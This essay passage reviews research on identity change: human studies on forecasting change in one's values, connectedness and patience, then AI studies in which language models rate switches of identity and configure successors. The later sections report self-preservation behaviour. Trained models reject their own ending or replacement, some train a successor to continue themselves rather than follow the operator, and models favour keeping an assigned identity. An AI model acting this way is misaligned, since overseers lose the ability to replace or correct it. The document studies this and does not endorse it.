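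They also tried to show that the mistake costs money. In a study of 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years, while the other said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play next week. This resembles Pettigrew's Disney World pass, which he would buy now and not enjoy at 80. However, the prices were hypothetical and the two groups were pricing different bands, some of which may no longer have been as good.

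Later research compared people's predictions with what happened to them. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) used a long-running American survey in which 3,909 people had rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. On average, their ratings changed by 0.15 points more than they expected. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that only 36% of people had predicted too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% predicted too much. They also found that people expected more improvement than they got.

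These findings are compatible. Suppose two people each expect to gain one point, but one gains three and the other loses three. Both underestimated how much they would change, but they also overestimated their average gain, which was zero. Both analyses still face the forecasting problem. Day-to-day moods also add to the measured change but not to the predicted change, and that alone could produce a gap of 0.15 points. Life satisfaction also isn't a value, so these data are little evidence about whether Aneri would foresee a change in her values.

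The largest recent study supports the original finding indirectly. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. People placed all five major personality traits among the seven most stable. The researchers then examined surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries. The traits changed about as much as most other characteristics, and sometimes more. For example, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations between 15 and 90, while self-esteem rose by only 0.22. The study is not a replication, because participants estimated average changes and did not have to recall their own past or predict their own future. It also left out values.

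Expecting to stay the same may be partly cultural, and it may sometimes be correct. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, about 80 British participants reported more change in their values over the last ten years than they expected over the next ten (a fairly large difference, Cohen's d = 0.72). Chinese participants reported about as much past change as they expected in the future. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience but did not expect to become more so. These beliefs roughly match an earlier meta-analysis's findings on how openness develops.

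### Felt connectedness and patience

Parfit thought it could be rational for someone who foresees a change in themselves to care less about the self who results from it. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether people do this. In their first experiment, 141 students who were about to graduate read a short passage claiming either that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation or that it is fixed by the end of adolescence. The students then chose between a $120 gift card next week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would win a card they had chosen. Those who had read that identity changes wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others. The passage accounted for about 4% of the variation in their choices.

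The second experiment, with 118 young adults, tested whether reading about change had made the students impatient just by making them less sure what they would want in a year. Half of the participants could wait to choose a shop until the card became usable. If uncertainty about their tastes explained the impatience, the passage should have affected this group less, but it affected both groups about equally. With only about 30 people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

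The students might also have guessed how the researchers expected them to respond to the passage. In the third experiment, 97 students all read the same balanced account of the evidence. They then judged how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay the same. Half were asked about two reasons and half about ten. Thinking of ten seemed harder, and the students asked about ten felt less connected to their later selves. They were also less patient in an imaginary purchase of a laptop whose price was falling, waiting 1.8 months less on average.

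The effects were small to moderate, and other evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Shane Frederick found no correlation between connectedness and patience. In a 2015 paper, Bartels and Urminsky argued that connectedness affects how people respond to reminders of what else they could buy. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate that paper, from 2026, which failed. People spent less when reminded, but how connected they felt made no difference. This is a reason not to rely too much on the experiments on patience, which had small samples, though it doesn't refute them.

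Urminsky and Bartels's review, *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, also connects this research with the common tendency to change plans the way Strotz's planner did. People feel that they will change more in the next six months than in the six months after that. Their discounting therefore looks like that of Parfit's Alice, whose trivial memories faded first, although a correlation can't show that they discount for the same reason she does.

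### Changes people refuse

Felt connectedness might also affect which changes people are willing to make. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported four studies of whether young, healthy people would take pills to improve various abilities. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. This difference disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the pill as enabling people to be who they were rather than enhancing who they were. How morally acceptable people found a pill predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

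These studies come closer than the other human experiments to asking people which self they would rather be. Every pill promised an improvement, so the people who refused didn't do so because they thought the new trait would be worse. The slogan's effect suggests they were reluctant to become someone else, but less so if they could see the new trait as already theirs. But the pills were imaginary, and someone who is miserable at parties might decide differently if offered a real one.

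Researchers have also asked directly which changes would make someone a different person. According to Urminsky and Bartels, moral traits matter most when people judge others. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that relatives of people with dementia felt they had lost more of the person if the disease changed moral behaviour than if it mainly affected other abilities, such as memory. When people judge themselves, they see a change as more disruptive if it affects a trait they believe causes many of their other traits, and no single kind of trait matters most. For example, someone who thinks her curiosity explains her career, friendships and politics would find losing it more disruptive than losing her taste for jazz.

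People also think improvements are less disruptive than declines, seemingly in part because they expect to improve. Sarah Molouki and Bartels separately varied whether a change was good, whether the person expected it and whether they wanted it. Changes that people expected and wanted disrupted their sense of being the same person least. So Giang would probably see caring more about frivolity as growth, while someone who dreaded the same change might say it would make him a different person.

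Such remarks are not usually about numerical identity. Urminsky and Bartels point out that someone may say she lost her grandmother years ago and also that she visited her grandmother today, without feeling any contradiction. So these studies can't settle whether Parfit's nobleman would literally cease to exist, but they suggest that judgements about continuity already include opinions about which changes are welcome. If that is right, Aneri can't decide whether to welcome a change by first asking whether it would leave her the same person.

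### Rating a switch of identity

Researchers can change a language model's account of itself by rewriting a few paragraphs of its instructions. In 2026, Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues did this for the project *The Artificial Self*. Their instructions told a model what "I" refers to, such as its trained parameters or its stable character. They then told the model that they might replace this identity with another, and showed it several unnamed descriptions of identities in random order. The model explained its reasoning and rated each switch from strongly negative to strongly positive.

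The first experiment used seven descriptions and 15 models from six companies, ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. These are the average ratings from models that held a different description:

| Identity on offer | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| The model's trained parameters | +0.59 |
| The same, in different words | +0.58 |
| The model's stable character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
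| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| Rules of behaviour, with no account of what the model is | −0.96 |
| The trained parameters, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

In the contradictory version, for example, each running copy is both fully the model and a completely separate entity. Every model rated this version below every coherent alternative.

The reworded description tested whether models respond to meaning or to style. In 14 of the 15 models, its rating was within 0.12 of the original's, which suggests that exact wording mattered little. But the models saw both versions in one list and could have matched their ratings for consistency. Also, when a model held one version and rated the other, its rating was counted as a rating of a switch, although both versions described the same identity.

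Averages like these leave out how models rate the identity they already have. To show this as well, the researchers made a table with a row for each assigned identity and a column for each identity on offer. In this invented example, ratings run from 1 to 5:

| Assigned identity | Offered character | Offered parameters | Offered minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Parameters | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
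| Minimal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A minimal identity is one sentence that gives the model's name and calls it an AI assistant. Models with this identity rate the character identity at 3.5 and the parameters identity at 3.0, so character is more attractive to a model that holds neither. But models with the parameters identity rate parameters at 4.5, above character, because holding any identity except the minimal one adds 1.5 points to its rating.

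The second experiment found a similar pattern with 13 models. They could identify with a single conversation, the trained parameters, all copies running at once, the whole model family, a character, or the model together with its tools and memory. Models with one of these six identities chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. Models with the minimal identity preferred to switch to another in 84% of trials, and their top choice was character for 11 of the 13 models.

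Depending on the model, the identity on offer explained 22% to 55% of the variation in ratings, and the model's assigned identity explained 15% to 55%. The rest came from differences between repeated trials. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most influenced by its assigned identity. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max, the identity on offer explained at least half the variation.

Models also preferred small changes to large ones. In a further test, the descriptions varied in how much agency they attributed to the model, in four steps from a mechanism to a full person. Ratings fell by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale for each step away from the assigned level. Pettigrew similarly suggested that people may give more weight to selves whose values are close to their own, but in this test a single paragraph had determined which descriptions were close.

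A model given the minimal identity still has all the dispositions it acquired in training, so its ratings of the other identities aren't neutral. For example, GPT-5.2 rated the rule-only identity at +0.55, while Claude Opus 4 rated it at −1.97. Most models favoured a cautious description of their own nature, on which it is merely useful to speak of them as having preferences, and several companies' guidelines encourage such caution. The ratings therefore mainly reflect how a model's developer trained it, rather than which identity is best for it.

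### Holding on to an incoherent identity

In the first experiment, the contradictory description was the only one of its kind, and models could compare it with a coherent version. A follow-up removed both of these advantages for the coherent identities. The researcher wrote contradictory versions of all six identities, never showed a model both versions of the same identity, and ran 4,200 trials with five models. Each coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory version.

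But models that held a contradictory identity often wanted to keep it. They gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of an assigned identity and a set of alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this, since both rated their assigned identity highest in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any contradiction. Grok 4.3 noticed contradictions in other descriptions but usually missed those in its own.

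Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often, and usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity. It sometimes still rated that identity highly, arguing that the contradictions reflected real uncertainty, or that someone had planted them and it could ignore them. The researcher found no case where it excused another identity this way. So even a model that can recognize an identity's flaws may apply a lower standard to its own.

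### Models that configure a successor

A model's instructions last for one conversation, but further training changes the model itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short answers to questions about what they are. They made five versions of each, which identified with the parameters, the running process, the model family, the current goal or the current preferences. The answers explained what "I" refers to and when it would end, but expressed no wish to continue. Hao and Ho then described situations in which the models had to choose between options. The table shows averages over the five models:

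| The model identifies with | Change in how often it rejects ending that thing | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Trains its successor as a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No extra training) | – | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Parameters | +45 points | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% | 48% |
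| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% | 43% |

The training usually made the models more willing to lose things they did not identify with, and it did not make them more resistant to change in general. A model that identified with its parameters usually accepted its own deletion if an identical copy would take over, because the same parameters would survive, but one that identified with its running process rarely accepted this. Parfit's readers disagree in much the same way about the man with a replica on Mars.

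Price argued that identity matters to a decision only if the agent cares about it, and the training answers included no instruction to care about it. The models may have learned to care from human writing, in which people usually want to go on existing.

The last column gives results for a scenario in which the models prepared a more capable successor that would replace them. They could train it as a continuation of themselves, as an individual that put their instructions first, or as one that followed the human operator. Models without extra training chose the successor that followed the operator 96% of the time. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation almost half the time. Hao and Ho describe this as acting against the operator's instructions, but choosing continuation isn't clearly disobedient, because the scenario offered it as an option.

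Hao and Ho also let the models adjust the training examples that would teach the successor what it is. The models favoured examples of their self-conception in 67% to 88% of responses. Even models that identified with their running process did so in 69% of responses, although no successor could be that process. The models may simply have been repeating what they had learned to say about themselves.

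A final scenario tested this explanation. A model that identified with its preferences, for instance, could decide whether its successor would have the same preferences or different ones, and whether the successor would identify with them. If the model's only goal was to spread the idea that one is one's preferences, it could do so through a successor with different preferences. It chose a successor that identified with different preferences in only 3% of responses, and passed on its own preferences in 96%. But the untrained models passed on their preferences in 98%, so the new self-conception cannot explain this result. It may show only that models tend to keep an existing configuration when nothing in the scenario favours changing it.

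### Evaluation or assignment

Models might rate their present identity highly because they judge it to be better, or simply because they were assigned it. The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from ratings of the identity limited to a single conversation. Models with minimal instructions found it the least attractive, but models that had been assigned it rated it 4.95 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.96 that models with the character identity gave theirs. Models that compared the two identities on their merits are unlikely to have given both ratings.

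An assigned preference may still be a preference. Aneri didn't choose the upbringing that made her value self-direction, and Broome would call it a cause of her preferences without denying that she has them. A better reason to doubt that the ratings show preferences is that models may treat their instructions as the correct answer. Grok 4.3 often gave an identity the top rating because it matched the instructions, which would be a good reason if the model had been asked which identity it currently had. Aneri's preference also explains much else about her, such as which jobs frustrate her, whereas the ratings came from single exchanges. They don't show whether a model's preference for its assigned identity would last through a long conversation, or whether the model would give up anything to keep that identity.

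The ratings are also weak evidence that models follow the argument for keeping one's values, which applies when a later self would choose differently. The "parameters" and "character" descriptions contained the same paragraph about honesty, helpfulness and curiosity, so switching between them would leave the model's stated values unchanged. An agent that cared only about promoting those values would have little reason to prefer either description.

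Hao and Ho's results also come from choices in imaginary situations, made by models they trained only once. But some instructions do affect what models do. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values to guide repeated improvements to a program. On one programming contest problem, all ten runs with a statement favouring openness to change scored higher than all ten with a statement favouring caution. The agents also wrote different kinds of programs.

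Liang and colleagues did not ask the agents to rate their values, but in one version of the experiment they let the agents revise the statements, and the differences in performance narrowed. This may mean that the agents moved away from their original values, which would be surprising if they valued them as highly as the models in the rating experiments valued their identities. Or the revised statements may just have been vaguer and given less guidance.
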